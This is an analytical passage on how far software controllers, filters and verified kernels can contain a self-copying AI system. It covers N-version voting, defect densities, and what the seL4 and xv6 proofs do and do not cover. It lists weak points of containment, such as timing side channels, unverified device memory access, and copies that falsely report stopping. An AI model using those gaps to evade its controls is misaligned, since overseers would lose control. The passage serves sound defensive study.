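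Testing cannot show that versions of a program fail independently at the low failure rates that matter here. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of two versions failing together in a given hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If shared mistakes raise that chance to 10⁻⁷, a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure, and engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

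Experiments can still show that independence fails at lower levels of reliability, where joint failures are common enough to count. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by Knight and Leveson, reports the best-known one. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, using fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

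Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure if any of a version's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the versions did well. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

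Some students had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one student forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

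Versions with different mistakes can also fail on the same input, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes this as the main insight from mathematical models of the problem. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails at random on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure on 1 input in a million, but the true rate is a tenth of a tenth of 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000.

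Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson later reported that groups of three versions failed on an average of 0.004 percent of inputs, about 17 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, each at the average rate, groups of three would have failed nearly 500 times less often than single versions, so correlated failures removed most of the expected gain.

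### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They objected that classroom programmers had written the versions by a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis and his co-authors conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also cited a UCLA study in which the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

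In their reply, Knight and Leveson said that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The 200 tests only screened the programs after the students had done their own testing. Coincident failures defeat a vote whether or not the faults behind them are identical, and Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the versions less room to differ.

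The best evidence in the reply comes from another experiment, in which a group led by a NASA researcher, and including one of the critics, analysed 20 programs from four universities. The programmers had used a method close to UCLA's, and the group also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. This result answers the complaint about method better than any argument about the students' competence could. But Knight and Leveson conceded that all these experiments used students, and their own conclusion covered only the one problem they had tested. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was another of the critics, still described fault correlation as debatable.

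AI programming agents have now made it easy to produce many versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 tests and were then run on a million inputs. Two or more of them failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

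Voting among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues concluded that the technique is useful in practice. These averages overstate how much voting helped most groups. One bad program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two good programs can outvote it. About 68 percent of the possible groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group, so voting barely helped them. The most common mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, appeared in programs from several agents and in all three languages.

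### A complex controller with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby found an arrangement in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

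Littlewood and Rushby call a system of the second kind "possibly perfect". Perfect here means only that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. They assign a probability to this property, *fault-freeness*, because assessors don't know whether a finished program has a dangerous fault. One way to interpret a 1 percent probability of imperfection is that 1 in 100 of the programs the same development process might have produced for the same problem would have a dangerous fault.

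Let pA be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect. The pair fails only if both systems fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The two probabilities can be multiplied because pB is the probability that B has a dangerous fault, and whether it has one does not depend on which demand arrives. Two failure probabilities could not be multiplied this way, because a demand that makes A fail is more likely to be a hard one that also makes B fail. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that if B has a dangerous fault, it fails every time A does.

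Suppose a complex controller misses 1 forbidden action in 1,000, and a simple filter behind it has a 1 percent chance of containing any fault that could let such an action through. If either can block an action by itself, the chance that a given forbidden action gets past both is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Testers could support the controller's figure with 4,600 failure-free tests, but they would need 460,000 to demonstrate 10⁻⁵ for the pair by testing alone.

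The calculation treats pA and pB as known. Assessors only have estimates, and multiplying them is safe only if the assessors' doubts about one system are independent of their doubts about the other. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that the engineers misunderstood the danger that both systems guard against. If the engineers did misunderstand it, pA is 1 in 100 and pB is 1 in 10. Otherwise both are practically zero. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the limit on the chance that both systems fail is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, ten times the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge this kind of dependence and derive a cautious limit that needs three estimates instead of two.

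Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* extends the result to systems that run continuously, using a failure rate in place of pA. It argues that the doubts about the two systems are independent when they concern whether each system meets its deadlines. Engineers can measure how long the complex system's tasks take, and calculate the simple system's worst-case times from models of its code and hardware. This argument still assumes that the deadlines are right, and a wrong deadline would defeat both systems.

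The figure of 10⁻⁵ applies to a single forbidden action. The total risk is at most 1 percent, however many attempts are made, because there is a 99 percent chance that the filter has no dangerous fault, in which case it blocks every attempt. The earlier formula for independent trials would make an escape almost certain over a million attempts, but it does not apply here because every attempt meets the same filter. The 1 percent limit is valuable for containing a growing population. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, which Strigini co-wrote, gives the chance of lifetime freedom from failure as one of two reasons for estimating a probability of imperfection.

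However, the complex controller would miss about a thousand of the million attempts, so it adds very little protection against a first escape. Almost all of that protection comes from the chance that the simple filter has no faults.

Claiming a pB of 1 percent requires strong evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that assessors are confident captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. The two interceptor experiments show how far ordinary programming falls short, even on a problem that takes only a few hundred lines of code. A million tests exposed a fault in 21 of the 27 student programs (78 percent) and 21 of the 48 written by AI agents (44 percent). The builders of the filter would need a method that brings the share of imperfect programs down to 1 percent.

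## How many defects does carefully built software contain?

The usual measure is *defect density*, the number of known faults per 1,000 lines of code. Because it counts only known faults, a program that nobody has examined has a density of zero, and the figure can rise for years while the code stays the same. Counts also differ in what they include. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, warned that anyone comparing densities should say whether they cover only faults that affect safety or everything down to spelling mistakes, and whether they include faults that developers found before the software entered service.

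Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb that ordinary software contains 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines. The rule is about 20 years old, and he calls it optimistic to assume that code has improved since. It still fits at least one recent case. The work in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uncovered 11 bugs in 6,657 lines of the teaching operating system xv6.

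Careful teams leave fewer defects. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reported that he and three other specialists had agreed that good practice at the time meant fewer than 1 defect per 1,000 delivered lines. He knew of no better results than those of Praxis, a British company that wrote programs in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language that lets tools rule out whole classes of mistakes. The table also gives counts for Space Shuttle flight software (Ogletree, 2001, *Space Shuttle GPCF*) and a security system called Tokeneer (Barnes, 2011, *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*).

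| Software | Faults per 1,000 lines | Way of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software (Heiser) | 1 to 3 | Rule of thumb |
| C programs under Les Hatton's strict coding rules, 2005 (Ladkin) | about 0.24 | Executable lines only |
| SHOLIS, a helicopter landing aid for ships, 1997 (Ladkin) | 0.22 | 27,000 lines, including comments and annotations |
| Mondex, a smart-card project, 1999 (Ladkin) | 0.04 | 100,000 lines, on the same basis |
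| Space Shuttle flight software, about 1996 to 2001 (Ogletree) | under 0.1 | Only lines that programmers had changed |
| Tokeneer core, as of 2011 (Barnes) | 0.5 | Five faults in 9,939 lines, without comments |

### What Tokeneer and the Shuttle cost

Tokeneer controls entry to a secure room using smart cards and fingerprints. The US National Security Agency paid Praxis to rebuild its core as an experiment in careful development. Three people working part-time for about a year wrote a 100-page mathematical specification, refined it into a design, and used tools to prove that the code had no run-time errors. Independent testers then simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks. The only failures they recorded against the project were two omissions from the user manual. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reported a defect density of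 zero.

In 2008 the whole project archive became available to outside researchers. By 2011 they had used better tools and critical reading of the code to find five faults in the core, three of them potential security holes. The program's known fault density therefore rose from zero to 0.5 per thousand lines. Ladkin's figure for SHOLIS includes comments and annotations in the line count. Counting Tokeneer's 16,564 lines of them would lower its density to 0.19, which would make it about as good as SHOLIS, although the table suggests it was twice as bad.

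The method did not take very much extra work. Over the whole project, the team produced 38 lines a day of the core, against 88 lines a day of supporting software written to ordinary good standards. Slides by Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006) report 28 lines a day for a high-security system with a defect density of 0.04, the same density as Mondex.

The Shuttle's software cost far more. In a 1993 review for NASA, the National Research Council put the cost of developing and checking it at about $100 million a year. The council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes about 420,000 lines of flight code, another 1.4 million lines for building and testing it, and a staff of about 275. The annual cost was therefore roughly $240 per line of flight code.

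Much of the money went toward time and repeated checking. Each release took three years, including nine months to settle the requirements and eight months for detailed testing. The testers had to assume the changed code was untested and run every segment of it. When someone found a fault, the team removed it, identified its cause, fixed the weakness in the process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults.

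This process achieved the density of under 0.1 when it was handling small changes. A typical release altered only 2 to 3 percent of the code. Ogletree's paper is mostly about what happened when the same organisation had to write a large new program, which was a kind of controller. Customers with equipment aboard the Shuttle wanted to run their own software on a laptop, which did not have to meet the Shuttle's reliability standards. The new program checked any hazardous command from the laptop before passing it on.

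The software arrived two months late, and more errors than expected reached the testers, who found many of them in time for the team to fix before release. Ogletree partly blamed the requirements, which allowed for 31 laptops although the first customer would probably use one. One module was three times as complex, by a standard measure, as any other module in the flight software. This is a little discouraging for containment, because a team with one of the best records in the world still had trouble with a command filter once the filter acquired features that nobody needed yet.

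Older Shuttle code also contained more faults than the table suggests. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, counted 2,764 errors that the team found in released versions before the first flight in 1981. In January 1986, after nearly five years of flights, the software still contained over 300 errors that people found over the next 25 years. If the program was about as long then as in 1996, that is 0.7 errors per 1,000 lines. This is consistent with Ogletree, who counted faults per changed line in a later period. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied 22 releases of the Shuttle software and found that some traditional defect measures do not apply to a program that keeps changing.

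### Why a density is not a failure rate

In September 1981 a Shuttle crew was practising an emergency landing in a simulator when all four main flight computers locked up together. The crew switched to the backup system, which worked. The four computers were running identical software, so they all had the same fault. A second call to a fuel-management routine had interrupted it before it finished setting itself up, and the routine then jumped to an arbitrary place in the program. The Shuttle had already flown once with this fault, which could take effect only if the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second.

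In March 1986 testers found another fault in the same part of the software. The fault had flown on 24 missions and would have cut off fuel to the small steering jets under similarly rare conditions. Switching to the backup would not have helped. Ogletree wrote in 2001 that nobody had discovered a critical error in this software during a flight. Yet all 24 of those missions carried a fault that could kill the crew, and it never caused a failure because the engines never failed in the way that would trigger it.

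Shuttle engineers could have looked harder for such faults. The Council's 1993 review criticised their inspections for paying little attention to abnormal conditions, such as crew mistakes and broken hardware. It quoted an earlier NASA-sponsored study which found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems that showed up late in testing. Handling those conditions better could have prevented over two-thirds of the most severe failures.

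In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM studied how rarely software faults cause failures, using design errors that customers had reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. As Ladkin recounts, a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years (60,000 months) of operation. IBM heard about them only because so many customers were running the software. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance comes from fixing the few that often cause trouble, and that people find these early in a program's life.

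Two programs with the same defect density can therefore behave very differently. A program with ten faults, each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years, will fail about once in 500 years. If one of those faults is replaced by one that causes a failure every month, the program will fail about 6,000 times as often at the same density. *Statistical Software Engineering* describes the Shuttle team as treating density as proportional to the failure rate. That may be reasonable for one team that keeps making the same kind of change to the same program, but it is a poor way to compare different programs.

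Adams's rare faults, which a single user could ignore, seem much more serious when the controlled system makes copies of itself. If 1.05 million copies each run behind an identical controller, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running will appear about 210 times a year, or roughly every 42 hours.

Even a perfect service record for the airliner fleet described earlier would not show that its software meets the requirement of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The fleet flies 90 million hours over its life. If its software never failed dangerously in that time, the record would support a rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 99 percent confidence, which is still some 50 times weaker than the requirement. The record would also count in full only if nobody changed the software in 30 years. Prokop, at NASA, collected software incidents in aerospace to learn where such software tends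 to misbehave, but a list of incidents cannot establish a failure rate because it leaves out the hours in which nothing went wrong.

Certified programs can still contain faults. Stroud's *Looking for needles in haystacks* describes the problems that come up when analysts examine the code of safety systems that have already passed certification. Ladkin thought it was a mistake to claim extremely low failure rates at all. Whenever an organisation argued that its system met such a target, he and his colleagues looked for errors in the argument, and by his account they always found some.

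### The software that does the containing

The programs that people use to contain other programs have a worse record than SHOLIS or the Shuttle. The lowest layer of this software is the operating system's *kernel*, which has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Heiser estimates that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. By the rule of thumb, each would have at least 10,000 faults, and Heiser, allowing for some improvement, still expects thousands. A public list of vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) shows about ten critical ones a year for Linux.

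Container runtimes, the programs behind products such as Docker's ordinary containers, do not avoid this problem. They set up partitions between programs, but all the programs share the machine's kernel, and a serious flaw in it can defeat every partition at once. This is presumably why Docker gives each AI agent a small virtual machine instead. A virtual machine has its own kernel and depends on a *hypervisor*, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. A hypervisor is usually a smaller target than a shared kernel, but the flaws that Babcock and colleagues found in 2017 showed that it is not a safe one.

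*Microkernels* go further by keeping only the essential functions in the kernel, typically tens of thousands of lines, and moving everything else into separate programs with fewer privileges. Heiser notes that researchers have nonetheless found critical vulnerabilities in systems built on the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. So a smaller kernel reduces the number of faults but doesn't eliminate them. The reduction can still be large. A driver for one network device takes 4,775 lines in Linux and 569 in LionsOS, a system that Heiser's university designed to be simple. At equal fault density, the shorter driver would have about an eighth as many faults.

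Android's hypervisor, pKVM, is a useful test because it is in real use and its security depends on a fairly simple rule about which program owns each block of memory. In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025) wrote a specification of pKVM that a computer could run. *Escaping the Quicksand*, a July 2026 draft by Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, explains how such a specification works. While the real program runs, a second program translates its detailed internal state into a simplified state, such as a table of which program owns each block. The specification defines which changes to the simplified state are allowed. Any other change means that either the program or the specification is wrong.

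Writing these specifications takes skilled people a long time. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, Katsura, Memarian and Sewell (2026) gave much of this work to an AI agent based on OpenAI's Codex. The agent wrote and refined specifications for a recent version of pKVM and found four substantial, previously unknown bugs. Some could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's memory. Every bug the agent classified as serious was real. The work took less than a month of human time and one ChatGPT Pro subscription.

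Four bugs are too few to estimate defect density reliably, and some may have been in code new to that version. But specialists had already studied this security-critical program with the same general method, and a search that used few resources still found ways its memory protection could fail. An attacker could presumably have run a similar search.

### More vulnerabilities, or more people looking?

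More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

The total counts vulnerabilities by when somebody reported them, which may be decades after a programmer introduced them, so it could double even if new programs were no worse than old ones. Better searching can produce an increase of this size. *FM-Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models looked for bugs in a compiler called CCC in two ways. A model found 57 bugs when the researchers simply asked it whether each piece of code met its specification, and 339 when they made it reason step by step about what must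 be true before and after each piece runs. The compiler was the same both times, so the search method alone raised its measured defect density about sixfold.

Another possible explanation is that software is getting worse, or at least that there is more of it. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod expect cheap AI programming to produce ever larger programs, with more places for exploitable mistakes. They add that AI will find some of these mistakes, but that there is no reason to think it will find them all, and that automated searching helps attackers at least as much as defenders. The yearly total cannot distinguish between the two explanations. That would require searching a fixed sample of old and new programs equally hard and comparing their defect densities.

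Better searching probably explains most of the increase, since the total rose quickly and so much code was already in use. That is not very reassuring, because the share of flaws that were exploited stayed at 1.4 percent. If the new searches had found mostly trivial flaws, that share should have fallen by about half. Instead, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. Older defect densities, including the best ones in the table, are also likely to be too low, because they came from weaker searches than people can now run.

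### Estimates for controllers of three sizes

Multiplying a fault density by a program's length gives the expected number of faults. The next table shows the results using the densities for the middle of the rule-of-thumb range, Tokeneer and Mondex.

| Length of controller | At 2 per 1,000 lines | At 0.5 | At 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines | 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 lines | 20 | 5 | 0.4 |
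| 1 million lines | 2,000 | 500 | 40 |

If faults are distributed randomly through the code, a program expected to contain m faults has none with probability e^(−m). A 1,000-line controller has a 14 percent chance of having no faults at the ordinary density, 61 percent at Tokeneer's and 96 percent at Mondex's. For 10,000 lines, the chance is less than 1 percent at Tokeneer's density and 67 percent at Mondex's. For a million lines, it is practically zero at any of these densities.

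Littlewood and Rushby's calculation required the simple filter to have at most a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault. Most faults in a large program are not dangerous. Orr reports that about 1 in 50 errors in the Shuttle's ascent and entry software could have killed the crew. In Tokeneer, however, three of the five defects were potential security holes, and a filter is more like Tokeneer because nearly all of a filter's code exists to stop something. With Tokeneer's proportion of dangerous defects and Mondex's defect density, a 1,000-line filter has a 2.4 percent chance of containing at least one dangerous fault. Its programmers would have to cut it to about 420 lines to reach 1 percent. At Tokeneer's own density, the limit would be just over 30 lines, enough to compare an address with a list but little else.

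These estimates leave out the trusted base. For a 420-line filter running on Linux, that base includes the kernel, which is far longer than anything in the table.

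## What does a proof of correctness establish, and what does it cost?

A machine-checked proof of correctness is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, detailed enough for a small checking program to verify every step. Careful programming alone leaves some chance that even a short filter contains a dangerous fault. A proof can rule out coding errors in the filter if the proof's assumptions are true. Engineers have also proved whole kernels correct, which covers part of the trusted base beneath the filter.

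### Proving a cap of fifty copies

Most proofs about kernels use *refinement*. The engineer writes an abstract specification, which describes what the system may do in as little detail as possible, then proves that every step the program can take matches a step the specification allows.

Suppose a controller has to enforce the limit "at most fifty copies". The specification needs only one number, n, for how many copies are running. It starts at 0, and the specification allows these steps:

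- start a copy if n is below 50, which raises n by 1
- stop a copy if n is above 0, which lowers n by 1
- refuse or ignore a message, which leaves n unchanged

The program instead stores the number of places left, *free*, which starts at 50. When a copy sends a request to start, the program checks whether *free* is above 0. If it is, the program subtracts 1 from *free* and lets the copy start. Otherwise, it refuses the request. When the program receives a message that a copy has stopped, it adds 1 to *free*.

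To connect the two, the engineer writes down a relation that should always hold:

n = 50 − free, with n between 0 and 50

The relation n = 50 − free holds at the beginning, when n is 0 and free is 50. For each step the program can take, the engineer then assumes that the relation holds before the step and checks that it holds afterwards. If a copy requests to start and free is above 0, then n is below 50, so the specification allows the start. Afterwards n is one higher and free is one lower, so the relation still holds. If free is 0, the program refuses the request and neither number changes.

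The proof fails at the stop message because the specification allows a stop only if n is above 0, and nothing in the program guarantees that. If a stray stop message arrives when no copies are running, free rises to 51, and the program will later let 51 copies run at once. A tester would find this bug only by sending a stray message to an idle controller and then starting 51 copies, but the engineer can't finish the proof without noticing the bug. After she adds a line that ignores stop messages when free is 50, every case works.

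Since the relation holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds after any number of steps in any order. The engineer can prove facts about the specification and apply them to the program. In the specification, n obviously never exceeds 50, so the program never counts more than 50 running copies.

The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, which testing could not do, so it holds however a self-modifying system chooses them. But it assumes that the messages are true. If a copy reports that it has stopped and then keeps running, n will be wrong, even though every step of the proof is still valid.

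### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known program with a proof of this kind is seL4, a microkernel that a team in Sydney proved correct in 2009. It runs in aircraft and electric cars. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) lists an older kernel, Kit, as the first whose program was directly verified, but Kit was written for a small, idealized processor without interrupts or devices.

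seL4 controls access through *capabilities*, tokens that each give a program one particular right, such as permission to send messages on one channel. A program without a capability for the network cannot reach the network. Heiser describes an arrangement in which untrusted programs can communicate only through a trusted one that acts as a firewall, which is how a controller would sit. The owner of a capability can revoke it at any time, so a supervisor can cut off a program that doesn't cooperate. A program that wants the kernel to create another thread must also supply the memory from its own share, which limits how far it can multiply inside the machine.

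In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain how the proofs fit together. The abstract specification describes everything a user of the kernel can observe, including what happens after an error. A second, executable specification adds the design details. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. This result, called *functional correctness*, rules out whole classes of faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or letting an attacker insert code into the kernel.

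A correct program can still be insecure if its specification allows something bad. The team therefore proved further properties of the abstract specification. *Integrity* means that a program cannot change anything without permission to write to it. *Confidentiality* means that a program cannot read, or even infer, another program's information without permission. Klein and colleagues found these properties much easier to prove about the specification than about the code. Because the code refines the specification, the properties also hold for the code.

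Confidentiality needs extra care because ordinary refinement does not always preserve it. For example, if a specification allows the kernel to answer a request with either 0 or 1, a program that always answers with a bit of someone's password meets the specification, even though it leaks that bit.

The proof covers seL4's C code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler produces from it. seL4's compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably has bugs. To avoid having to trust it, the team built tools that prove the finished machine code behaves as the C proof assumes. If the compiler makes a mistake that matters, this check fails and the engineers can fix it.

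A US military research programme tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter made by Boeing. The programme gave a team of attackers full control of a Linux virtual machine on the helicopter's computer, as if they had already broken in. They could not escape the virtual machine or interfere with the critical software beside it, although the same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. Klein and colleagues say this does not prove security. The test is relevant evidence because confining a hostile program to a virtual machine is similar to containing a self-replicating or self-improving system.

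### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The trusted base of seL4 is much smaller than that of Linux, but it includes several things that matter for containment:

- The processor has to work as its manual describes. Some memory chips develop errors if a program accesses them in an extreme pattern, and a proof about software cannot prevent that.
- The code that starts the kernel has to leave it in the right initial state.
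- A small amount of assembly code has to be right, along with some simplified assumptions about caches, the interrupt controller and switching between programs.
- Devices that can read and write memory directly have to stay within bounds. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel covers the hardware that translates memory addresses for devices. The same is true of debugging interfaces.
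- Timing can leak information. Programs that share a processor also share its caches, so one program can learn about another from how long its own memory accesses take.

Device access is a problem for AI systems because graphics processors are devices of this kind. Timing matters if the limit includes preventing copies from communicating with each other. Heiser's colleagues are working on a defence called time protection, but in June *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) still described obstacles to proving it.

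Testing also relies on assumptions, about the machine as well as the inputs. Klein and colleagues point out that testers rarely run tests on the machine where the software will be used. Even tests that exercised every decision in the code could miss a fault that writes wrong data into the tables controlling memory access.

The proofs also apply only to certain configurations of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification* slides listed 18 of 32 as verified in 2024. In March 2026, Heiser reported that the proofs covered only a single processor core, so they did not apply to a kernel running on two or more. They also did not cover the newer features for limiting how much processor time a program can use, though he expected that proof in 2027.

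One gap has closed since March. Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, a widely used type, by the middle of the year, and the seL4 Foundation has since announced that the company Proofcraft completed it. Progress on timing is harder to judge. Heiser reported that his group had redone its analysis of the kernel's worst-case running time for RISC-V, an open processor design. But the group's project page, Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, describes the calculated times as not yet meaningful, because they still use placeholder values for how long instructions take.

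A controller running on seL4 would need its own proof because it is a separate program. It would probably also need a network driver and other services that seL4 does not provide. LionsOS is a simple operating system that Heiser's university builds on seL4. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and Heiser expects their verification to finish in 2027.

### Eleven person-years or twenty?

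Heiser puts the effort for the first functional correctness proof at 11 person-years, for 200,000 lines of proof about 8,500 lines of C. Klein and colleagues put it at about 20 person-years over four years. Heiser's figure is lower because it excludes work on reusable frameworks, such as tools and libraries. It is the better comparison for a project that already has those frameworks, while the higher figure suits one starting from nothing. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* gives a total of 22 person-years.

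Using the higher figure, Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that each line of the kernel required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. At 220 working days a year, even the lower figure amounts to only about 3.5 verified lines per person-day, about a tenth of Praxis's rate for Tokeneer's core, which had more limited proofs.

Klein and colleagues estimate that seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, but less than traditional certification at the highest assurance level, which relies on documents and testing. The ratio of proof to code also varies between projects. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, the figures in Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) work out to just over five lines of proof per line of compiler code.

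### Why a changing controller costs more

Heiser states that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which would mean that doubling the specification quadruples the work. The evidence comes from three studies of seL4 that Klein and colleagues summarise.

The first study compared the specification of each kernel operation with the C code that implements it, and found that their lengths grow in proportion. Another found that the effort of writing a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length. The remaining study looked at thousands of theorems in six projects, four of them parts of seL4. It measured the size of a theorem's statement by counting the definitions it depends on, and found that the length of the proof grew roughly with the square of that number.

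These results don't firmly establish a single law. The studies measured different things, since the number of definitions behind a theorem is not the length of a specification. The quadratic relationship was also much weaker in most of the projects until the researchers stopped counting definitions that a proof never used. A wider survey of about 200 collections of proofs found a good fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among those. Klein and colleagues say that the results "seem to" indicate a quadratic relationship and that more work is needed. I would treat it as a rule of thumb for kernel-like software.

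The rule implies that a small controller takes relatively little work to verify. Scaling seL4's 11 person-years down in proportion to length gives about six months of work for a 420-line filter, and scaling by the square of length gives about a week. The true figure probably lies between the two, because some work, such as learning the tools, doesn't shrink with the program. An organisation worried about containment could have afforded a proof anywhere in that range, even before AI made proofs cheaper.

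Each feature added to a controller takes more effort to verify than the last. If proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and each feature adds the same amount to the specification, the tenth feature takes 19 times as much effort as the first, because 10² − 9² = 19. Splitting the controller into independent modules reduces the effort. Heiser calculates that k equal modules would take 1/k as much effort as a single block, but he calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original. Splitting also works poorly for a kernel like seL4, whose functions depend heavily on one another.

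Donaldson reports that when the seL4 team added a single feature, called reply capabilities, updating the proofs took about a person-year, or roughly a tenth of the original effort. Amazon Web Services also had trouble maintaining proofs for a verified authorization engine, which decides whether to allow each request and so is a kind of controller. Tools that search for proofs automatically can fail after a small, unrelated edit. Amazon's engineers say this problem got worse as the code grew and eventually delayed releases.

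Because of delays like these, if somebody discovers a dangerous gap in the controller's rules, the operators must either keep running the old rules, which have a proof, or switch to better ones that don't have one yet.

### The xv6 proof

AI has greatly changed the work these proofs require. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system. The project took 102 days, including building their framework, MachCSL. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 24 for seL4. Tools generated about a fifth of it, and the agents wrote the rest.

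The project took less than one person-year of ordinary working days, even if both researchers worked every day. They typed 6,058 instructions, half of them no longer than 13 words, and spent under $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, not counting the rent for some cloud computers. The comparison with seL4's 11 or 20 person-years is rough, because the kernels and theorems differ. But xv6 was in some ways harder to verify, because it runs on several processor cores at once, contains a file system, and wasn't designed for verification.

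MachCSL starts from a formal model of a RISC-V computer and proves facts about the kernel's actual machine code, so neither the C language nor the compiler has to be trusted. To keep the proof manageable, each part of it "owns" certain memory and devices and deals only with those. When code takes a lock, its proof gains ownership of whatever the lock protects. This rule exposed one of the 11 bugs. A function changed the record of a process's parent without taking the right lock, so its proof did not own that record and could not continue.

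Another bug resembles the stray stop message in the copy counter. The kernel counted the links to each file but never checked whether the counter had reached its maximum. A program could create so many links that the count wrapped around to a negative number, and deleting a link would then crash the kernel. A third bug could make the processor run leftover instructions from a different program. These bugs remained in xv6 even though it is well known and many people have read it closely.

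The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", for instance, the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. This holds for any timing of the processor cores and after any number of power cuts. The theorem depends on more general results, including that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory.

The theorem does not guarantee that the system ever does anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. That may be acceptable in a controller that only blocks actions, because a frozen controller lets nothing through, but not in one that has to shut down excess copies. The theorem also does not rule out one program leaking data to another. seL4's confidentiality proof covers such leaks, except those through timing.

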